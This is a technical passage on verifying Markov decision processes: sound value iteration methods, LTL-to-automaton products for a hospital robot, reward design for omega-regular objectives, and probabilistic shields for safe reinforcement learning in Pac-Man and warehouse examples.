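The machine eventually leaves its loop, so its two sequences meet. The sequences may not meet if an agent can stay in a loop forever. Ashok and colleagues explain that, in general, the lower sequence rises to the least fixed point, which is the true value, while the upper sequence approaches the greatest fixed point. These fixed points can differ when the model contains an end component, such as the riverbank where the robot could wait.

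Palasamudram and colleagues show this with a small example in which two non-goal states form an end component. Their lower bounds start at 0 and their upper bounds at 1, and they never move because each state takes its new bounds from the other. The bounds of the starting state then settle at 0.5 and 1. A state that goes to the goal or into the loop with probability 0.5 each would have these bounds, since the lower bound is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 and the upper bound is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1. The true value is 0.5, but more rounds will never bring the upper bound down to it.

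The remedy is to collapse each end component into a single state before or during iteration. The new state keeps every action that can lead out of the component and drops those that only move the agent around inside it. If no action is left, the agent can never reach the goal from there, so the state gets the value 0. In the example, this lowers the starting state's upper bound to 0.5.

Collapsing doesn't change the true values. Inside an end component, the agent can travel from any state to any other with probability 1, so it can reach the best exit from every state, and all the states have the same value. On the riverbank, collapsing removes only the option to wait. The upper bound at A then depends on the ice and the bridge, and falls to 0.96.

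The lowest achievable risk, $W$, needs a different correction. At A the robot can stay dry forever, so the true risk is 0. But an upper sequence that starts at 1 falls only to 0.04, the risk of the bridge, because waiting then preserves that value. This error overestimates the risk, which is safer than underestimating it but could make a designer reject a harmless state. To prevent it, the program first finds all the states from which the agent can avoid the unsafe states forever and sets their risk to 0. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, a 2021 paper on rounding errors, notes that searches of this kind use only the graph of possible transitions and do no arithmetic with the probabilities.

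### Reaching an upper bound sooner

Interval iteration is slow on the machine because it assumes the worst about every unfinished run. Quatmann and Katoen's sound value iteration uses the finished runs to estimate how the others will end. For models without choices, it computes two numbers for each state $s$ whose value is unknown: the probability $r_k(s)$ that a run from $s$ has reached the target within $k$ steps, and the probability $u_k(s)$ that it is still undecided after $k$ steps. The ratio

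$$\frac{r_k(s)}{1 - u_k(s)}$$

is the share of decided runs that ended at the target. If $m$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest of these ratios over all the undecided states, the true probability from $s$ lies between $r_k(s) + u_k(s)\,m$ and $r_k(s) + u_k(s)\,M$.

For the upper bound, let $h$ be the highest true probability in any undecided state, and let $t$ be a state that has it. After $k$ steps, a run from $t$ has reached the target, has ended elsewhere, or is still in an undecided state, where its chance of reaching the target is at most $h$. So $h \le r_k(t) + u_k(t)\,h$, and solving for $h$ shows that it is at most the ratio at $t$. The lower bound follows in the same way, with the inequality reversed.

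For the machine, the two bounds meet after one step. At that point $r_1 = 0.001$ and $u_1 = 0.998$, so 0.2% of runs are decided, and half of those have ended in harm. Because the machine has only one undecided state, $m$ and $M$ are both 0.5, which makes both bounds 0.5.

The method works less well when the states differ. Suppose the machine first passes through a start-up state, from which it fails with probability 0.2, finishes with probability 0.3, and enters the loop with probability 0.5. Its risk of failure from start-up is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45. After one step, the ratios are 0.4 at start-up and 0.5 in the loop, which bound this risk between 0.40 and 0.45. After 100 steps, the lower bound has risen only to 0.415. Solving the loop first and then the start-up state would avoid this delay, and Quatmann and Katoen show how to combine their method with such an ordering. On their benchmarks,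 sound value iteration was about 20% faster than interval iteration on average. They also extend the method to MDPs.

Hartmanns and Kaminski's optimistic value iteration builds on the observation that plain value iteration usually gives accurate results, but without a proof of their accuracy.

1. Run plain value iteration until the usual rule stops it. This gives a lower bound for every state.
2. Guess an upper bound by adding the desired accuracy to every value.
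3. Update the guess. If no value rises, the guess is a valid upper bound. If the two bounds are also close enough, return their midpoint.
4. If every value rises, or an upper value drops below a lower one, discard the guess and return to step 1 with a smaller threshold. In the remaining cases, keep updating both sets of values.

The test in step 3 works because if one table is at least as high as another in every state, it still is after both are updated. Value iteration starts from a table of zeros, and the guess starts at least that high, so after each round of updates the guess is still at least as high as value iteration's lower bound. Updating the guess never raises it, so the original guess is also at least as high as every lower bound and the value they approach. Anyone can repeat the test with a single update. Unlike the lower bounds that Chatterjee and colleagues certify, an upper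 bound doesn't need distances to the goal.

For a risk, the test also provides a policy. If the designer chooses in each state an action whose upper bound, averaged over the next states, is no higher than the state's own bound, the resulting policy's risk stays within the bound.

For the machine, the first guess would be 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.003. One update raises it to about 0.004, so the algorithm discards it. Any guess below 0.5 rises and any guess above 0.5 falls, so the algorithm can't succeed until the lower bound has passed 0.499, in round 3,105. It therefore needs about as many rounds as interval iteration, but most of them update only one set of values. In Hartmanns and Kaminski's example, the true value is 0.5 and the desired accuracy is 0.05. Plain iteration stops at 0.42, and the guess of 0.47 rises. After four more rounds of plain iteration, a guess of 0.524 falls to 0.519 while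 the lower bound reaches 0.479, and the algorithm returns their midpoint, 0.499.

The algorithm may never finish, since a guess can be above the true value and still fail the test. Adding the same amount to every state's estimate is a crude way to guess. Winkler and Katoen (2023), in *Certificates for Probabilistic Pushdown Automata via Optimistic Value Iteration*, study recursive programs, where the equations can multiply unknown probabilities. Their version calculates how much to add to each state's estimate relative to the others, and they prove that it finds an upper bound in finite time under mild conditions.

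### Solving for the value directly

Linear programming, the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints, needs no stopping rule in principle. For the highest probability of reaching a goal, the program looks for numbers $x_s$ between 0 and 1 that

$$\text{minimise } \sum_s x_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_s \ge \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,x_{s'} \ \text{ for every action } a \in A(s),$$

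with $x_s = 1$ at goal states and $x_s = 0$ at unsafe ones. The constraints are the test from optimistic value iteration, written as inequalities. Every table that satisfies them is a valid upper bound, and the lowest such table is the true value.

For the machine's risk, the failed state replaces the goal. The only constraint is then $x \ge 0.001 + 0.998\,x$, so the minimum is 0.5. On the riverbank, the constraint for waiting is $x_A \ge x_A$, which has no effect because it is always true. The constraints for the bridge and the path from B then give 0.96 without any collapsing. Finding the lowest achievable risk requires maximising with the inequalities reversed, after setting the risk to 0 wherever the agent can avoid harm forever.

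Some algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, but most solvers round their numbers and accept small violations of the constraints. A solver that tolerated a violation of $10^{-6}$ could return 0.4995 for the machine, an error 500 times the tolerance. The two chains are harder. Hartmanns and colleagues found that the commercial solver Gurobi gave correct answers for chains of up to 18 states at its default tolerance and up to 28 at its tightest setting. For longer chains it returned about 1/2. Solvers that use exact fractions avoid this problem but take much longer.

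Policy iteration can go wrong for a similar reason. Hartmanns and colleagues describe a state with two actions. One reaches the goal with probability 0.1. The other returns the agent to the same state with probability $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is small, and otherwise leads to the goal or to failure with equal probability. An agent that keeps choosing the second action succeeds with probability 0.5. But if the current policy uses the first action, trying the second action once improves the value by only $0.4\,\delta$. With the machine's exit probabilities, $\delta = 0.002$ and the improvement is 0.0008. If the program evaluates policies to within 0.001, the error can be larger than the improvement, and the program may keep the policy that succeeds with probability 0.1.

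### Speed and wrong answers on benchmarks

Hartmanns and colleagues tested the methods on 80 problems with a time limit of 15 minutes. They counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the true value by more than 0.1%. They had no reference value for nine of the problems, so they could not detect errors there. The table gives the results for Storm. Rational search is a version of value iteration that finds exact fractions.

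| Method | No error found | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain value iteration | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Interval iteration | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Optimistic value iteration | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Linear programming (Gurobi) | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Rational search | 25 | 0 | 55 |
| Exact linear programming (SoPlex) | 10 | 0 | 70 |

Plain value iteration was the fastest method, and it was correct on most problems. Guaranteeing the result usually takes only modestly longer. In Hartmanns and Kaminski's earlier tests, optimistic value iteration mostly took less than 50% longer than plain value iteration. Linear programming has a better worst-case running time but did poorly, although Gurobi solved more problems with additional preprocessing.

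In the newer results, Hartmanns and colleagues found no clear winner among interval iteration, sound value iteration and optimistic value iteration, although the papers that introduced the latter two had reported clear gains over interval iteration. The newer benchmark set also includes more problems with end components, and on several of these, optimistic value iteration finished only after the end components were collapsed. Hartmanns and Kaminski had presented it as an advantage of optimistic value iteration that it did not need this step to find maximum probabilities, and all their benchmarks had finished without it.

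Plain value iteration does much worse on some kinds of problem. Hartmanns and colleagues also tested the algorithms on 200 models from a system that monitors a machine in operation and estimates the risk of letting it continue. Like the two chains, these models contain many transitions back to the starting state, and plain value iteration gave wrong answers on many of them. Policy iteration and linear programming did clearly better. A low error rate on general benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that plain value iteration will be accurate in a particular safety application.

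A sound algorithm can still give wrong answers if its implementation is faulty. In mcsta, interval iteration gave 12 wrong answers on the 80 problems and sound value iteration gave 13, compared with 7 for plain value iteration. Hartmanns and colleagues attribute this at least partly to bugs in the code that collapses end components. Rounding can also cause errors by pushing a computed upper bound below the true value.

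Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues address both problems in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025). They used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify interval iteration from the definition of an MDP down to low-level code, including the direction in which the computer rounds each number. In their experiments, the verified program was competitive in speed with the leading unverified ones.

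## A hospital delivery robot: turning temporal-logic rules into goal states

The river robot had to reach one place and stay out of another, but many instructions also concern the order of events. Suppose a hospital robot has to collect a blood sample from a fridge and then take it to the laboratory, and must not enter the ward until it has disinfected itself. Suppose also that its floor plan has 40 squares. The ward takes up six, the fridge, the laboratory and the disinfection station take up one each, and the remaining 31 are corridor.

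The goal can't be defined as a set of squares, because arriving at the laboratory completes the task only if the robot has already been to the fridge. Similarly, the ward is unsafe only if the robot has not yet been to the station. The state therefore has to include part of the robot's history, and a standard construction determines which part from the temporal-logic formula.

### From a formula to an automaton

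In LTL, using the weak "until" W, the task is

$$\mathrm{F}(\textit{fridge} \wedge \mathrm{F}\,\textit{lab}) \;\wedge\; (\neg\textit{ward}\ \mathrm{W}\ \textit{station}).$$

The first half requires a visit to the fridge and a later visit to the laboratory. The second half keeps the robot out of the ward until it has been to the station, but doesn't require it to visit either. Words such as *ward* are labels, and the designer lists which labels are true on each square.

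An automaton is a simple machine that reads these labels step by step and changes its own state in response. The one for this formula needs seven states. Six combine the progress of the sample (not collected, collected or delivered) with whether the robot has disinfected itself, and the seventh records a violation. The fridge label changes "not collected" to "collected", and the laboratory label changes "collected" to "delivered". The station label permanently changes "not disinfected" to "disinfected". If the automaton reads the ward label while the robot is not disinfected, it moves to the violation state and stays there.

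### The product of the map and the automaton

Each state of the product MDP is a pair $(s,q)$ of a square and an automaton state, and the robot has the same actions as before. Under action $a$, the probability of moving from $(s,q)$ to $(s',q')$ is $P(s,a,s')$ if the labels of $s'$ take the automaton from $q$ to $q'$, and 0 otherwise. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) instead uses the labels of the square that the robot is leaving, so the automaton registers each square's labels one step later.

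The full product has 40 × 7 = 280 states, but the designer can merge many of them. All pairs with a violation become one unsafe state. If the robot has delivered the sample and is disinfected, nothing it does later can violate the formula, so these pairs become a goal state. A robot that delivers the sample without being disinfected could still violate the formula by driving into the ward afterwards. But it is certain to satisfy the formula if it stays in the laboratory forever, so the designer can count this delivery as a success too, provided that the robot then stops.

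That leaves four automaton states for an unfinished task, which combine with the floor plan's 40 states to make 160 pairs. Eighteen of these can never occur. For example, the robot can't be in the ward undisinfected without a violation. Adding the goal and the unsafe state to the remaining 142 pairs gives a product with 144 states. The highest probability of satisfying the formula is now the reach-avoid probability $V$ at the starting pair, and value iteration can compute it as it did for the river.

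The extra memory can change the best action on a square. Suppose the robot is at a junction with the sample. The ward route takes three steps and reaches the laboratory with probability 0.98. The public corridor takes five steps and reaches it with probability 0.90. On either route, the robot otherwise breaks down. A detour to the station and back takes four steps and always succeeds. A disinfected robot should take the ward route. An undisinfected robot should go to the station first and then take the ward route, which also gives it a 0.98 probability of reaching the laboratory.

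A policy based only on the robot's square would have to choose the same action both times. If it chose the station, the robot would travel back and forth forever. If it chose the ward, an undisinfected robot would break the rule. Only the corridor would get such a robot to the laboratory, with probability 0.90.

### Deadlines as counters

To require delivery within $k$ steps, the designer includes the number of remaining steps in the state. Each move lowers this counter by 1. If the robot has not delivered when the counter reaches 0, it enters an absorbing "late" state. The 142 unfinished pairs each need up to $k$ copies, so the model has at most $142k + 3$ states, or 14,203 for $k = 100$.

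The counter can change the decision at the junction. An undisinfected robot with at least seven steps left should make the detour, because disinfecting takes four steps and going through the ward takes three. With five or six steps left it should take the corridor, and with fewer it cannot arrive in time. Baier, Hermanns and Katoen note in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking* that limits on steps or costs therefore require a policy with memory, as the river crossing before nightfall did.

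Each round of value iteration represents one step, so the program can handle the deadline without storing all these copies at once. It runs exactly $k$ rounds on the 144 states and needs no stopping rule. If the robot is to follow the best actions, the program has to save them from each round.

A counter can also start partway through a run. If the sample spoils 30 steps after collection, only the 71 unfinished pairs in which the robot has the sample need copies. The model then has at most 71 + 71 × 30 + 3 = 2,204 states.

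The growth is linear in $k$ but exponential in the number of digits in $k$. A deadline of a million steps, for example, takes only seven digits to write. Baier and colleagues report that when actions use different amounts of a resource, such as battery charge, maximising the probability of success without exceeding a limit on total use is PSPACE-hard, even in models without cycles. Researchers do not expect PSPACE-hard problems to have polynomial-time algorithms.

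### Patrolling forever

At night the robot instead has to patrol both wings forever. In LTL this is G F *east* ∧ G F *west*, which means that at every moment, a visit to each wing must still lie ahead. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) shows a three-state automaton for the same task with two offices. The automaton stays in one state until the robot visits one office, stays in a second until the robot visits the other, and then passes through an accepting state before it starts again. This is a Büchi automaton, which accepts any run that passes through accepting states infinitely often.

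Omega-regular objectives include all LTL formulas and some further requirements on infinite runs. For a patrol, no product state can be a goal in the earlier sense, because a robot that has completed a million rounds may still stop patrolling. Success depends instead on which states the robot keeps revisiting forever. Baier and colleagues credit de Alfaro with the observation that, under any policy, the states and actions that a run repeats forever form an end component with probability 1. Conversely, an agent that stays inside an end component can keep revisiting all of its states.

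For a Büchi automaton, an end component of the product is accepting if it contains an accepting state. Once the robot reaches an accepting end component, it can satisfy the formula with probability 1, but if it never settles in one, it fails with probability 1. The highest probability of satisfying the formula therefore equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component.

Suppose the robot starts in the basement. The old lift takes it to the ground floor with probability 0.9 and otherwise gets stuck for good. The new lift always works, but it leads to an upper floor with access only to the east wing. On the ground floor, a fire door between the wings opens on only 30% of attempts. The robot can keep trying the door, so the ground floor is an accepting end component. The upper floor is an end component too, but not an accepting one. The robot should therefore take the old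 lift, which gives it a 0.9 chance of patrolling forever.

If the robot has a 0.001 chance of breaking down permanently each time it crosses between the wings, no end component contains both wings, because a robot that keeps crossing eventually breaks down. The highest probability falls from 0.9 to 0, although the robot would make about a thousand crossings before breaking down. A policy that never leaves the basement now scores as well as any other, so the objective no longer gives any reason to patrol. To fix this, a designer could include repairs in the model or require a fixed number of rounds.

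### The graph first, then the probabilities

In 1995, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, settled how hard it is to check LTL formulas on models of this kind. Palasamudram and colleagues credit them with a two-step method for computing the highest probability of satisfying a formula on the product:

1. Find the set $X$ of states from which some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1.
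2. Compute the highest probability of reaching $X$.

The first step depends only on which transitions are possible. Its result is the same whether the fire door opens on 30% of attempts or 3%, but changes if the chance of a breakdown rises from 0 to 0.001.

To find the accepting end components, a program divides the graph into parts in which every state can reach every other. It deletes any action that may lead out of its part, divides the graph again, and repeats this until nothing changes. It then keeps the parts that contain an accepting state.

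Next, it looks for all the states that can reach these components with certainty. Forejt and colleagues give an algorithm that starts with every state as a candidate. Working backwards from the target, it marks a state if one of its actions may lead to a marked state and cannot lead outside the candidates. It then removes the unmarked states from the candidates and restarts the marking from the target, until there are no more states to remove.

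In the version without breakdowns, the first pass marks the basement, because the old lift may lead to the ground floor. It does not mark the stuck lift or the upper floor, so it removes both. The second pass removes the basement, because the old lift may lead to a state that is no longer a candidate. The third pass changes nothing, and $X$ is the ground floor.

Only the second step uses the sizes of the probabilities, and it is the same reachability problem as in the river example. Reachability is therefore the core computation for every LTL and omega-regular task. Stopping value iteration early carries the same risks in all of them, and the same methods can bound the error.

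The division also reduces what a learner has to find out. In *Reduction Techniques for Model Checking and Learning in MDPs*, Bharadwaj, Le Roux and colleagues show that the highest probability of reaching a target does not depend on the exact transition probabilities inside an end component, or on those of actions in states where this highest probability is 0 or 1. A learner that knows which transitions are possible can skip estimating these probabilities and use its samples to estimate others, such as how often the old lift gets stuck.

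All of this assumes a finite model. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2016) studies models with a continuum of states, such as the energy levels in a power network. In these models, a wide class of omega-regular tasks reduces to either reaching a set of states once or visiting it infinitely often. The paper treats the first problem in detail but gives only an initial account of the second, which it describes as much more involved.

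### What the translation costs

Courcoubetis and Yannakakis showed that checking whether a model satisfies an LTL formula with probability 1 under every policy takes time quadratic in the size of the model and doubly exponential in the length of the formula. They also proved that the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, so no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. Baier and colleagues attribute one exponential to translating the formula into an automaton and the other to making that automaton deterministic.

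Even a simple formula can require a large memory. To visit ten rooms in any order, the robot must remember which ones it has visited, and there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possibilities. On the 40-square floor this gives 40,960 pairs. If the order is fixed, 11 memory states are enough. Formulas in practice are often short. In 20 of the 21 problems Hahn and colleagues tested, the automaton had at most nine states. The largest had 25, for the task of collecting three types of coupon while incurring at most one of two types of penalty.

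A deterministic automaton has one next state at each step, while a nondeterministic automaton may have several. The nondeterministic automaton accepts a run if at least one sequence of choices meets its acceptance condition, but the right choice can depend on events that have not happened yet. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis showed that an intermediate kind is enough. These automata may be nondeterministic at first but are deterministic once they reach an accepting state, and later authors call them limit-deterministic.

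For example, the formula F G ¬*ward* means that from some moment on, the robot never enters the ward again. The automaton must choose nondeterministically when that moment has come. In the product, this choice becomes an extra action that commits the robot to staying out from then on. If the robot enters the ward after taking this action, the run counts as a failure. Under the best policy, the robot therefore takes the action only once it has reached a region where it can avoid the ward forever.

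### Learning without the model

A learner needs the graph to carry out the first step and the transition probabilities to carry out the second. A learner without either can still run the automaton alongside its trials, because running it requires only the labels. The difficulty is choosing rewards that lead the learner to the right policy.

In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues took the rewards directly from a Rabin automaton, which has one or more pairs of sets of transitions, one set good and the other bad. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run makes good transitions infinitely often and bad transitions only finitely often. The scheme picks a pair, rewards its good transitions and penalises its bad ones.

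Hahn and colleagues show how this fails on a grid of four cells. The agent must eventually stay forever in one of two good cells and must never enter a forbidden cell. From the start, the action *go* leads to one good cell with probability $p$ and to the other with probability $1-p$. The action *rest* keeps the agent where it is. Going once and then resting succeeds with probability 1. But the two good cells belong to different pairs. A learner rewarded for only one pair will leave the other pair's good cell and try again, although *go* may then take it to the forbidden cell. With $p = 0.5$, it succeeds with probability 2/3 and otherwise enters the forbidden cell.

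Average rewards can also mislead a learner when there is only one condition. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that makes an accepting transition every ten steps with one that makes them at every step in half of its runs and never in the other half. With a reward of 1 for each accepting transition, the first policy averages 0.1 and the second 0.5, so the learner prefers the second even though it fails half the time.

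Their own method uses a limit-deterministic automaton and turns the task into reachability. Whenever the run makes an accepting transition, it jumps to an added goal state with probability $1-\zeta$ and otherwise continues. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the goal with probability 1. A run with only $n$ of them should count as a failure, but it reaches the goal with probability $1-\zeta^n$. For a run that makes ten accepting transitions before a breakdown, this probability is 0.65 at $\zeta = 0.9$ and 0.10 at $\zeta = 0.99$.

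Hahn and colleagues prove that the best policy for the new goal is also best for the formula once $\zeta$ is close enough to 1. Let $g$ be the gap in success probability between the best policies and the next best, and let $f$ be the largest expected number of accepting transitions that a policy makes before its run settles in an end component. The result holds whenever $(1-\zeta)f < g$. With $f = 20$ and $g = 0.05$, for example, any $\zeta$ above 0.9975 works. The learner knows neither $f$ nor $g$, so choosing $\zeta$ is difficult in the same way as choosing a discount factor.

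A high $\zeta$ also delays the reward. At 0.9975, even a perfect patrol needs 400 accepting transitions on average to reach the goal. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) call this the drawback of their translation, because training episodes must be long. They replace the translation with a scheme equivalent to a form of discounting. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* instead includes a counter of accepting visits in the product. The rewards can then start very small and grow with each visit, so the first few visits, which a failing run may also make, earn little.

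Le and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*, return to average rewards and prove when they can work. They first give a case where average rewards fail. A car has to visit a petrol station exactly once and can otherwise drive around a loop. Its long-run average reward is the loop's average reward whether it visits the station once and then stays on the loop or never visits the station, so no reward that depends only on the current transition can distinguish success from failure.

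Le and colleagues solve this with a reward machine, a reward function with a finite memory. They choose one action for each state of an accepting end component, so that an agent following these actions keeps satisfying the formula. The machine gives rewards only as long as the agent follows them. If it gave a reward of 1 for every step inside the component, a robot that stood still in the east wing forever would receive as much as one that patrolled both wings. If the learner does not know which transitions are possible, the machine also has to record all those observed so far, which makes it exponentially large.

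Le and colleagues search for an optimal policy by solving a series of discounted problems. In round $k$, the discount factor is $1 - 1/k$, the permitted error is $1/k$, and the learning algorithm may fail with probability $1/k^2$. These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round on every policy is optimal. The algorithm cannot detect when it has reached that round. Palasamudram and colleagues object that the discount factors are unrelated to the structure of the MDP and so don't help explain when an optimal policy appears. They learn reachability directly and use the product to extend their result to LTL.

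### Wrong formulas and hidden labels

A perfect translation preserves any mistake in the formula. The delivery formula mentions the fridge and the laboratory but not the sample, so a robot that drives past the fridge with an empty tray and on to the laboratory satisfies it. It also lets the robot disinfect itself once, pass through an isolation room and then enter the ward. To prevent this, the designer can add

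$$\mathrm{G}\big(\textit{isolation} \rightarrow (\neg\textit{ward}\ \mathrm{W}\ \textit{station})\big).$$

The automaton still needs only seven states, because the isolation label changes "disinfected" back to "not disinfected". The computation would not have shown that this rule was missing.

Small differences in notation matter too. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must never visit a conference room while the room is busy, which is written G(*busy* → ¬*conference*). Moving the brackets gives (G *busy*) → ¬*conference*, which means only that if the room is busy forever, the robot does not start in it. A robot that starts elsewhere satisfies this formula whatever it does later.

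The robot must also be able to observe the labels. Suppose the lamp at the disinfection station fails unnoticed on 2% of visits. The automaton would still record "disinfected" after every visit, so the computed risk of entering the ward undisinfected would be 0, but a robot that enters after one visit would break the rule in 2% of runs. Including the failure in the model corrects the computed risk, but the state then includes whether the robot has actually been disinfected, which the robot cannot observe.

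Such a model is a partially observable MDP, and the two-step method no longer applies. Baier and colleagues report that even the answers to yes-or-no questions about these models can depend on the exact probabilities, so the graph alone is not enough. No algorithm can determine in every case whether some policy has a positive chance of visiting a set of states infinitely often, which makes the question undecidable. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) lists further undecidable cases for models whose probabilities are also uncertain. Restricting the robot to finite memory makes some of these questions decidable, but they still take exponential time in the worst case. A sensor that checks the lamp would be a simpler solution for the hospital.

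## Pac-Man: blocking actions by their probability of leading to harm

A program can calculate the hospital robot's whole policy in advance because the product model has only 144 states. Pac-Man has too many states for that. In this arcade game, the player steers a figure through a maze to eat dots, and loses if a ghost catches the figure. Every dot doubles the number of states, because it may be there or already eaten. A reinforcement-learning agent can learn the game by trial and error, but the ghosts catch it over and over while it learns. A shield prevents some of these failures by looking up the risk of each action and blocking those that are too dangerous. The agent learns to score points with the remaining actions.

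### From forbidden actions to risky ones

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, introduced shields that enforce a temporal-logic formula without exception. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) describe how to calculate a shield by treating the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move. The calculation works backwards from the unsafe states and marks a state as dangerous if, whatever the agent does there, the environment can respond in a way that leads to an unsafe or dangerous state. The shield then blocks every action that may lead to either kind of state. If the model is right and the starting state is not dangerous, the agent never enters an unsafe state, even during training.

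At the river, this shield blocks both the ice and the bridge because the robot may end up in the water on either route, so the robot can only wait. A probabilistic shield is less strict. As in the river example, it averages $W$ over the states that an action $a$ may lead to. This average, written $Q_W(s,a)$, is the least risk still achievable after that action, and the shield blocks $a$ if $Q_W(s,a)$ is above a limit.

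The shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or replace a blocked action with an allowed one afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues warn that replacing actions can interfere with learning. If the agent chose the ice and the shield sent it over the bridge, the learning algorithm has to credit the reward to the bridge.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, gave the first version with probabilities, which they had put forward in 2018 in an early draft of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. Bouton and colleagues developed a similar method independently. The shield of Jansen and colleagues has no fixed limit. It compares each action with the safest one in the same state and allows $a$ if

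$$\lambda\,Q_W(s,a) \le \min_{a'} Q_W(s,a'),$$

where the designer chooses $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the agent may take only the safest actions, at $\lambda = 0.5$ it may take up to twice the lowest risk, and at $\lambda = 0$ it may do anything.

Suppose Pac-Man stands at a junction where going north has a risk of 0.02, east 0.03 and south 0.10. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the shield allows north and east. If the ghosts close in and the risks rise to 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90, the shield still allows north and east, whereas a fixed limit of 0.05 would block all three. A shield with a fixed limit therefore needs a fallback for these states, such as taking the safest available action.

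The relative rule has the opposite weakness when a safe action exists. If the lowest risk is 0, then for any $\lambda$ above 0 the rule blocks every action that carries risk, however small. At the river it would again leave the robot waiting. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, observed this on all four of their test models. Each model had a policy with no risk, and the relative shield allowed no risky choices.

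### A model with ghosts and no dots

The dots affect the score but not the danger, so Jansen and colleagues calculated the risks on a smaller model that contains only the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and whose turn it is to move. For the classic maze, this model has about $10^{12}$ states, while the full game has about $10^{50}$. The difference is a factor of $10^{38}$, roughly the number of combinations of eaten and uneaten dots when there are 126 of them ($2^{126}$).

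The model also needs probabilities for the ghosts' moves. Jansen and colleagues watched each ghost in small mazes and counted how often it took each corridor, depending on Pac-Man's direction and whether he was near or far. They turned these counts into probabilities, which they also used in larger mazes. The calculated risks are only as accurate as these estimates. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) shows that a shield that treats estimates as exact can exceed its safety limit.

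Even $10^{12}$ states are too many to handle at once, so Jansen and colleagues looked only ten steps ahead. This lets the program ignore ghosts that are too far away to reach Pac-Man in time, and it limits how far errors in the ghost model can build up. It also helps distinguish safer actions from riskier ones, because over an unlimited time the ghosts often catch Pac-Man with probability 1 whatever he does.

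They also calculated the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results. Two ghosts with risks of 0.1 and 0.2 give a combined risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. This saves a lot of computation, but it can miss a trap. Suppose one ghost approaches from each end of a corridor. Pac-Man could escape from either ghost alone by running the other way, so each separate risk is 0. The combined risk is therefore also 0, although the two ghosts together are certain to catch him.

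The largest maze still took 269,426 separate calculations and about five and a half hours on one processor core.

### Training with and without the shield

In these experiments, the agent gained 10 points for each dot and lost 1 for each step. It gained 500 for clearing the maze and lost 500 when a ghost caught it, and either event ended the game. The table gives averages over 300 training games.

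| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze. In the largest one, the agent won almost no games with or without the shield, but it survived longer with it. Its average score with the shield was 340 after the 500-point penalty for losing, so it ate at least 84 dots per game, compared with at least 37 without the shield.

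The shield gives little assurance that the agent will survive a whole game. Games ended only in a win or a capture, so the same figures mean that the ghosts caught the shielded agent in 60% of games in the second maze and 93% in the third. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, a shield that looks ten steps ahead cannot keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. They also loosened the shield during play by lowering $\lambda$ to allow more actions whenever the agent stopped making progress, and they restored it once the agent moved on.

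In their other test, a robotic forklift fetches packages in a warehouse and has to avoid other forklifts in narrow corridors. The shield covered only the crossings nearest the exit, because that is the most crowded place. Without a shield, the forklift completed 16% of its training runs, with an average score of −186. Shielding two crossings raised these figures to 31% and −28, shielding four raised them to 59% and 303, and shielding eight raised them to 71% and 420. Shielding more than eight made little difference. If the danger is concentrated in a few places, a designer can avoid most of the calculation by shielding only those places.

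Allowing some risk can also help the agent learn. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package past buildings, with a wind that pushed it off course 5% of the time. They used fixed limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 on the risk of a crash within 20 steps. With a limit of 0, the drone learned to fly around the buildings, which lowered its reward. With the other two limits, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly farther from them than an unshielded drone did. It also learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded drone. Stricter limits led to fewer crashes during training.

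### Why a limit on each step does not limit the total

Könighofer and colleagues use a short example to show that the total risk can exceed a limit that the shield checks at every step. An agent passes through four states in a row. In each, action *A* takes it safely to the next state, while action *B* takes it there with probability 0.9 and into an unsafe state with probability 0.1. The designer wants a total risk of at most 0.1, so the agent may use *B* only once.

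At the first state, the shield allows *B*, because the agent could choose *A* from then on and keep the total risk at 0.1. At the second state, the shield repeats the calculation from that state and allows *B* again. An agent that chooses *B* all four times has a risk of $1 - 0.9^4 = 0.34$. In a chain of 44 such states, the risk would be 0.99, even though no single choice would exceed the limit.

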